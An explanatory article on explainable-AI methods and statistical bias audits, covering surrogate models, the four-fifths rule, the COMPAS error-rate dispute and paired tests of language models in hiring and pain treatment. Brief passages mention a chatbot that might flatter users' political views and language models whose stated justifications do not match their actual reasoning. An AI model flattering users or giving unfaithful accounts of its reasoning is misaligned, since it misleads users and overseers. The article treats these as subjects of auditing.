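# Explainable AI methods: statistical tests for bias and surrogate models of a system's behaviour

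## What explainable AI is, its main families and its basic terms

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for finding out why an AI system produces its outputs. A bank's developers use them to look for mistakes in a credit model, a regulator to check a hiring tool for discrimination, and a rejected applicant to get a reason for the decision. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran a four-year research programme under this name, used a more demanding definition. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Most methods fall well short of this definition. They provide one kind of evidence, such as a gap in approval rates, a ranking of inputs or an approximate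 rule, and a person has to judge how much to conclude from it.

### A trained model as a function

A trained model is a function from features to an output. A feature is one piece of the input, such as an applicant's income or a word in a prompt. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) writes the model as b: 𝒳ᵐ → 𝒴, where m is the number of features and 𝒴 is the set of possible outputs. A learning algorithm produces b from past records with known answers. Language models are also functions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) defines one as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token. The system samples a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until it draws a stop token.

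An invented loan model is small enough to write out in full:

score = 0.1 + 0.3I + 0.1L + 0.4IP

I is 1 for an applicant with high income, L is 1 for one with low debt, and P is 1 for one who lives in postcode A; each is 0 otherwise. The lender approves at a score of 0.6 or more.

| Income and postcode | Score if L = 0 | Score if L = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 0, P = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | reject |
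| I = 0, P = 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | reject |
| I = 1, P = 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | reject |
| I = 1, P = 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | approve |

So an applicant needs both high income and the right postcode. Low debt adds 0.1 to every score and never changes a decision.

The applicants come from two groups of equal size, X and Y. 80% of X and 20% of Y live in postcode A, and the groups differ in nothing else. I and L are each 1 for half of the applicants, independently of each other, postcode and group. Group is not an input to the model.

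### Black boxes and query access

Anyone can check the loan model by hand. A deep neural network has millions of learned parameters or more, so no person can follow the whole computation, even though each step is ordinary arithmetic. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an investigator can see but whose inner workings she cannot see or cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are a company's property. Disclosure would remove the secrecy but do little to make a complicated function easier to understand.

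Query access is permission only to send a system inputs and read its outputs. This is enough for the loan model, whose whole function can be recovered with eight queries. But a model with forty yes-or-no features has over a trillion possible inputs, and a language model has vastly more, so the investigator must choose which to try. Queries can reveal failures in such systems, but a thousand queries that find none do not rule them out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box.

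*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit, queries are easy to repeat, and the method works on any kind of model. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that a rigorous audit needs more than query access.

Access beyond querying a system takes several forms. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial internal information, such as the probabilities behind each sampled token, and "white-box" for full access to weights, activations (the values that the network's units take on a given input) and gradients, with the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code and documentation. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish investigators who can query the system at will from those who have less access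 and hold only a fixed set of decision records. The difference is large because investigators with only records can count and compare past decisions but cannot experiment.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree, a short list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) suggests a strict test of whether a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test, a deep tree or a linear model with thousands of terms can be more opaque than a compact neural network.

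A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate method. It may be useful even if it reveals little about how the model works. Lipton compares this to people, who explain their decisions in words although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the system's behaviour over all inputs. "You were rejected because you live outside postcode A" is a correct local explanation for an applicant with high income. It would be misleading for a neighbour with low income, because moving house would not have helped. The global explanation is that the lender approves when I and P are both 1.

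A surrogate model is a common kind of post hoc explanation. It is a model, usually simpler than the system under study, trained to reproduce that system's outputs. Fidelity measures how closely the two sets of outputs match on stated inputs. Guidotti and colleagues calculate it like accuracy, but compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's outputs instead of the true answers. Suppose an analyst approximates the loan model with the rule "approve everyone with high income". The rule differs from the model for people with high income outside postcode A, who make up a quarter of all applicants, so its fidelity is 75%. Its fidelity is 90% among group X but only 60% among group Y, so an overall figure can hide where a surrogate fails.

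Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, and argues that no surrogate can have perfect fidelity, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. This argument holds when the original is too complicated to follow. It does not apply to a count of how often each group gets a loan, because the count does not imitate the model.

### Three meanings of bias

A system is biased if its outputs systematically depend on something they should not. People use the word "bias" for three findings, and evidence for one may not support another.

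Bias can mean a gap between groups. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Guidotti and colleagues describe how ProPublica journalists found that, among people who did not reoffend, the score rated Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white ones.

Bias can mean that a system uses a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race or sex that decisions cannot lawfully or fairly be based on. It can also mean that the system uses a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that had no field for ethnicity. Guidotti and colleagues report that the program used surnames and places of birth, and that it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities of getting an interview.

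Bias can also mean reliance on an irrelevant cue, with no protected group involved. One image classifier described in the same survey distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

COMPAS shows why the meanings need to be kept separate. ProPublica also fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. If so, a surrogate that includes race could match the scores well but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. This objection undermines the inference from the linear model to the features COMPAS uses, but not the finding of a gap in error rates.

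The loan model has a gap because group X gets loans more often than group Y. The lender never uses group, but postcode is a proxy for it. Postcode is also an irrelevant cue if it doesn't predict repayment, but nobody can tell from the formula whether it does.

### The main families of methods

The simplest family of methods compares decisions across groups. An investigator tallies the system's decisions for each group and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. She needs only records of past decisions and does not have to know which features the system takes as input.

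An investigator can test whether a feature affects a system's output by changing that feature, holding the rest fixed and querying the system again. For a loan applicant with high income, switching feature P from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8 and turns a rejection into an approval, but the same switch has no effect for an applicant with low income.

An attribution is a number that expresses how much a feature contributed to an output, measured against a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. Shapley values, for example, use a formula from game theory to average a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features. For images, researchers often use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly, and draw the result as a heat map over the picture. Calculating gradients exactly requires access to the model's internals.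 Rudin objects that heat maps show which pixels matter but not how the model uses them. As an example, she prints two heat maps of one photograph that look essentially the same, although one is presented as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have to change for the answer to be yes. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would alter the decision. For the applicant with high income and the wrong postcode, that change is a move to postcode A. Often many different changes would alter the decision, and the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns in *Annexe 3* of its guidance that the choice of one can look arbitrary.

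A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce a system's outputs on many inputs. It suits someone who wants a rough description of what the system does. A global surrogate, often a decision tree, covers the whole range of inputs. A local surrogate covers only inputs close to the one behind a particular decision. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the system's outputs on slightly altered copies of a single input.

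For robots and game-playing programs, which act over many steps, the interesting question may be what goal their behaviour serves. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer this objective by looking for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that the observed behaviour would maximise.

Another family of methods examines a model's internals to find out what information the model represents and how it uses that information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, she can train a small classifier on the network's activations to detect whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can detect this, she has much stronger evidence than the conversations could provide that the chatbot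 will not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that these tools are imperfect and still under development.

Developers can also avoid the problem by building an interpretable model from the start, so that the model is its own explanation. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces performance. Gunning and Aha see an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and illustrate it with a graph on which deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability. Rudin points out that an earlier version of the graph was not based on data and had no units on its axes. As counter-evidence, she cites a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset and readable models helped the team find errors in the data. She also cites a three-rule model that uses only age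 and past crimes and predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Both cases involve tables of meaningful features. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

### From rule extraction to closed language models

AI systems were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. MYCIN, an early-1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha judge that such traces fell short of what users needed and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. Neural networks had no hand-written rules to list. By the 1990s, researchers were trying to extract if-then rules from trained networks, and Rudin dates the field to the early 1990s at the latest.

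DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and closed it in 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Work began in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The agency backed three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, training interpretable models, and "model induction", which treats any model as a black box and experiments on it to infer an approximate explainable model. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, applicable from May 2018, gave people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions, though legal scholars disagreed about the extent of that claim.

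The number of explanation methods grew faster than the number of ways to check them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications relevant to the technical evaluation of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, but there is no agreed standard among them. They also note that different methods can give conflicting explanations of a model's output on the same input.

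Large language models then combined both kinds of black box, since the most capable ones are too complicated to follow and many can be used only through a company's interface. Outside evaluators get only somewhat better access than customers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can often only query the model, sometimes with its written reasoning visible, and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because the justifications that language models give tend not to match their actual reasoning, as Casper and colleagues note.

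Some researchers have gone back to surrogates. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) work from generated text alone. They train one model to score how well sentences in a prompt fit sentences in the response, then use it to train a small network that estimates how much each prompt sentence influenced a chosen response sentence. Once trained, the small network needs no further queries to the language model.

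## Comparing a system's decisions across groups

An investigator can test a system for bias without querying it, using only a file of its past decisions. In this section, "bias" means a gap between groups. The investigator sorts the people in the file by group, calculates a rate for each group, and checks whether the rates differ by more than chance would produce. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about which rate to calculate.

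### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, such as a job or a loan. The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

ratio = P(selected | group with the lower rate) / P(selected | group with the higher rate)

In the loan model, 80% of group X live in postcode A and half of those have high income, so 40% of group X get loans. Only 20% of group Y live in postcode A, and half of those have high income, so 10% of group Y get loans. The ratio of group Y's loan rate to group X's is 0.25.

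US employment agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a benchmark for this ratio in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that the selection procedure is related to the job. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent a rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts for White House review in October 2026. Employees could still sue for disparate impact without the guidelines, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act.

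The ratio depends on which outcome the investigator counts. If an employer accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which passes comfortably, but the employer rejects women at five times the rate of men.

### Chance and sample size

Even a lender that ignored group entirely would rarely approve exactly the same share of both, because one group's applicants might happen to have higher incomes that month. The usual test for this divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

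z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and r is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups really had the same rate, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, and by convention a value outside that range counts as statistically significant.

With 200 applicants from each group, the lender approves 80 from X and 20 from Y. The combined rate is 0.25, the denominator is about 0.043, and z is 0.30/0.043, or about 6.9. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large. With ten applicants from each group and approvals of four and one, the ratio of approval rates is still 0.25, but z is only 1.5. An exact test, which is better for numbers this small, gives a 30% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance. The lender uses the same formula in both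 cases, but ten applicants per group are too few to reveal the disparity.

Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a system approves 50% of one group and 49% of another, with 100,000 people in each, z is about 4.5 although the ratio of the approval rates is 0.98. An investigator therefore needs the size of the gap as well as its significance. She should also count her comparisons, since twenty comparisons at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average if there are no real differences.

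### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were correct. If the file also records what happened to people afterwards, an investigator can compare mistakes. Take a risk score that labels some defendants high-risk, and call a defendant a reoffender if the records show a new offence. Three rates matter here:

- False positive rate (FPR) = P(high-risk | did not reoffend)
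- False negative rate (FNR) = P(low-risk | reoffended)
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = P(reoffended | high-risk)

The first two measures show how the system labelled people who behaved in a given way. Positive predictive value (PPV) starts from the label, which is all a judge has when making a decision, and shows what share of the people labelled positive did what the system predicted.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. In symbols, P(reoffended | score = s, group) is the same for every group at every value of s. Predictive parity requires that people above a cut-off, taken together, reoffend at the same rate in each group, which means the groups have equal positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive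 parity. If most people above the cut-off score 10 in one group and 6 in another, the average reoffending rates above the cut-off will differ between the groups.

All these measures are difficult to apply to lending and hiring because the records hold no outcomes for rejected applicants. A lender, for example, learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. For the loan model, an investigator could calculate how often approved borrowers default, but not how many reliable applicants the lender turned away.

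### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known use of these measures is the argument over the COMPAS score. In 2016, ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to public criminal records (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4 as high-risk. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years.

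| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica bases its case on the two error rates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalysed the data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company relies on the last row, PPV, because a high-risk label was followed by rearrest about equally often in both groups. The z formula gives 12.8 for the gap in false positive rates, so that gap is certainly not due to chance. It gives just under 1.96 for the gap in PPV, which is small and on the border of significance.

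Other objections to ProPublica's figures matter less. Some critics said a cut-off of 4 was too low and 7 would be fairer, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance in error rates at 7 too. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year files. This inflates the base rates (the share of each group that reoffends) and PPV. It should have little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

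### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Let p be a group's base rate. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the score catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the number of correct high-risk labels is

TP = pN(1 − FNR)

PPV is the share of all high-risk labels that are correct, so the number of incorrect ones is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides FP by the number of people who did not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N. Substituting and cancelling N gives

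FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, this equation makes their false positive rates different. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups:

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 200 | 100 |
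| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

This result can occur even if nobody used group membership, or anything correlated with it for a bad reason. The equation does not determine how large the imbalance is or which of the two error rates it appears in.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Their first condition is a stricter form of calibration, under which, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 must reoffend. They add two balance conditions, which require the average score of reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and the average score of non-reoffenders to be the same in both groups. No scoring method can satisfy all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

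A little algebra shows why. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and c the average score of non-reoffenders, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = pa + (1 − p)c

and therefore p(1 − a) = (1 − p)c. If a is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = c/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be as well. If a equals 1, then c must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

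Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if the groups have approximately equal base rates or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's estimates.

These results show that the imbalance in errors in ProPublica's table is not evidence that COMPAS uses race, because some imbalance was unavoidable given different rearrest rates and similar PPV. But an unavoidable imbalance can still hurt people. Chouldechova considers a policy that sets one sentence for everyone labelled high-risk and a shorter one for everyone else. The average difference in sentence between Black and white non-reoffenders is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the high-risk sentence were 12 months and the low-risk sentence zero, Black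 defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 5.4 months on average and their white counterparts 2.8.

A court could choose to equalise the error rates, but it would have to give up something else. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, with PPV also held at the white level, would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let PPV differ, for example by giving each race its own cut-off. Separate cut-offs would shrink the gap between groups, but they would openly use a protected attribute, which is another meaning of bias. Statistics can be used to estimate the effects of each option, but choosing between them is a moral and legal decision.

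### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Error rates and calibration are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes used to calculate them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American health providers used to find patients who needed extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

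The system predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients who were equally ill. Correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who tested this system only on its own target would have passed it, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups. The researchers found the bias when they also looked at the patients' actual illnesses. The study is strong evidence of bias in this system, and the same mechanism could operate wherever spending is used as a measure of need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

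The obvious remedy is to choose a better outcome, which is possible only if one has been recorded. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure for comparing candidate outcomes and tries it on three (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs), using records from 1,024 patients. It reports that a sample this small is enough to pick the least biased of the three.

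The COMPAS score is supposed to predict crime, but the records used to test it contain arrests. According to FBI figures Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people she counts as not reoffending probably did. If police caught offenders from both groups equally often, this would add error to both groups' figures. But suppose half of each group reoffends, and police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records would then show reoffending rates of 40% and 25%, even though the true rates are the same. A score could be perfectly calibrated to those records and still exaggerate the difference between the groups, and no test on the same records would reveal it.

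### Groups that are small, or that nobody compares

An average over a large group can hide a failure in part of it. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates for each combination of gender and skin type. Overall error rates ran from about 6% to 12%, but they were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

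Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This suggests that the gap came from how companies built and tested their products, and that publicity pushed the companies named in the first audit to fix it, but a comparison of five companies with no control group doesn't prove either claim. In a much larger audit, also in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others, with wide variation between developers.

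Buolamwini and Gebru could collect more faces when they needed them, but someone working from existing records usually can't add more data. ProPublica fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores to estimate how each characteristic relates to the chance of a higher score, with the others held fixed. The estimate for Native American defendants was almost three times as large as the one for Black defendants, but its margin of error was eleven times as large, so it supports no firm conclusion. Other groups are large enough to study but get little attention. Most of the COMPAS debate compares Black and white defendants, but *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, on the grounds that a tool developed mainly on white people may not work as well for other groups.

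### The cause of a gap, and what to hold fixed

Comparing two groups' rates doesn't show why they differ. In the loan model, postcode causes the gap between X's 40% approval rate and Y's 10%. A lender that looked up each applicant's group and then approved applicants at random, with a 40% chance for X and a 10% chance for Y, would produce the same rates. The comparison also leaves out people who never applied, so an employer whose advertisements put women off could still select equal proportions of the women and men who did apply.

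Groups may differ in factors that legitimately affect a decision, so the standard approach is to hold those factors fixed. Among non-reoffenders in the COMPAS data, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were 1.72 times as high. These factors account for part of the gap, but a substantial part remains, which could come from the use of race, a factor missing from the data, or a badly specified adjustment. Her regression assumes that each additional year of age has the same effect on the log-odds of a high-risk label, so it is open to Rudin's objection that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear.

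The harder problem is deciding which factors are legitimate. Holding income fixed doesn't remove the gap in the loan model. Among high earners, the lender approves 80% of X and 20% of Y, so the ratio is still 0.25. Holding postcode fixed does remove it, because the lender approves half of each group in postcode A and nobody elsewhere. An investigator who considers postcode a fair measure of risk will conclude that there is no bias, while one who considers it a proxy for group will object that the adjustment has removed the bias from the comparison. Their disagreement can't be settled from the decision records. Repayment data could show whether postcode predicts repayment, but the investigators would still have to decide whether a lender may use it.

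Each factor added to the adjustment also divides the data into smaller subgroups, which can leave too few people for a real gap to be statistically significant. When Chouldechova simulated sentences at each level of charge, Black defendants received longer sentences at every level except the most serious, where she had too few cases to find a significant difference.

These comparisons require records of group membership, and in the United States fewer of these records may be kept. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EEOC sent for review a rule that would end the requirement for larger private employers to file annual counts of their employees by race and sex. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the duty to keep data on job applicants by race, sex and ethnicity. Some states, including California and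 Illinois, have their own reporting requirements.

Investigators without such records often estimate race from surname and address, and the gap they measure depends on how they use the estimate. Suppose an investigator studying the loan model knows only postcodes, and labels everyone in postcode A as X and everyone else as Y. She finds approval rates of 50% for X and 0% for Y, which exaggerates the true gap of 40% to 10%, because postcode determines both her label and the lender's decision. If she instead counts each person in postcode A as 80% X and 20% Y, and each person outside it as 20% X and 80% Y, she gets the true rates.

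That second method works here only because the lender treats X and Y alike within a postcode. If a lender approved every member of X and no member of Y, the method would give approval rates of 68% for X and 32% for Y, understating the gap by about two-thirds.

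## Changing one attribute and comparing the outputs

To find out why two groups fare differently, an investigator who can query the system can change one detail of a case and compare the outputs. Researchers call this a paired test or a counterfactual audit. If the system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, then the changed detail caused any difference between the outputs. In this section, "bias" means that a system uses a protected attribute or a proxy for one.

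### How a paired test works

The investigator starts with a set of cases, such as a hundred loan applications. She writes two versions of each case that differ only in the attribute, or in a signal of it such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect. She sends both versions to the system, several times each if its answers vary, and subtracts one output from the other. Her estimate is the average difference over the n cases:

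d = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ, a = 1) − f(xᵢ, a = 0)]

Here f is the system's output, a is the attribute, and xᵢ is everything in case i that stays the same. A 95% interval for the mean difference d is roughly d ± 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. Since both versions describe the same applicant, differences in qualifications between applicants cancel out.

In the loan model, changing an applicant's group label does not affect the decision, but changing the postcode reverses it for the half of applicants who have high incomes.

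A paired test changes only the group label and checks whether the system's output changes. It would find no difference for a lender that ignores the label, even if that lender approves 40% of group X and 10% of group Y. Comparing the groups' approval rates would reveal that gap. If a lender closed the gap by giving each group its own cut-off, the group comparison would find nothing, but the paired test would show that the lender uses the label.

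### From job applications to language models

The design comes from field experiments on employers. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago under names that suggested a Black or a white applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A larger experiment in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies, found a gap of 1.6 points.

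Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of employers. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names, and matched them to 6,006 real job postings. They asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs per model.

Only pairs with different decisions affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted just the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an uneven split:

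χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

Here b and c are the two counts. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Release | Gap in favour of white names (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
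| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and seven still favoured Black names after correction for the number of models. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. The researchers suggest that the reversal happened because developers tried to train prejudice out of their models. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare training methods.

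Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions in 1,775 pairs (7%), but these were split almost evenly between favouring Black and white names. Some of the differences may be due to particular names, and others to noise.

### Separating bias from noise

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings that should prevent this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of identical repeats. If changing a patient's race altered 8% of the agent's decisions, that would not by itself be evidence of bias.

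To account for random variation, a test can compare how often answers change when the attribute changes with how often they change when the same prompt is repeated. *Instability Floors* (2026) shows that this comparison is insensitive to bias. Suppose a system approves one version of a case with probability p and the other with probability p + δ, and each answer is an independent draw. The rate of differing answers between the two versions is then only δ² higher than the rate between identical repeats, averaged over both versions. If the system approves one name 50% of the time and another 60%, the two names get different answers in 50% of pairs, while identical repeats differ in 49%. A ten-point bias therefore adds only one point to the rate of changed answers. The average difference in approvals shows the full ten points because it keeps track of direction.

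Young and Matthews applied these precautions to pain treatment. They tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, and the prompt either stated the patient's identity or signalled it with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale.

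The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first of their two studies, which tested four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity, with the same white male patient getting the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital would therefore need to audit the exact configuration it uses.

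### Why audits disagree

Audits of the same system can reach opposite conclusions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists audits that all presented candidates one at a time, yet some found favouritism towards women and minorities and others found penalties for minority applicants. The audits differ in their models, cases, signals and measures all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the disagreement. Several newer experiments vary these choices more systematically.

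Early audits used short, artificial prompts. For more realistic ones, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a language model to help write scenarios for 70 kinds of decision, such as insurance, and varied the subject's age, race and gender. Claude 2.0 was more likely to recommend a good outcome for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to do so for older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal reduced these differences considerably. Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70 scenarios, and some were faulty. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes five, including two in which "yes" was the bad outcome, such as permanently suspending someone's account.

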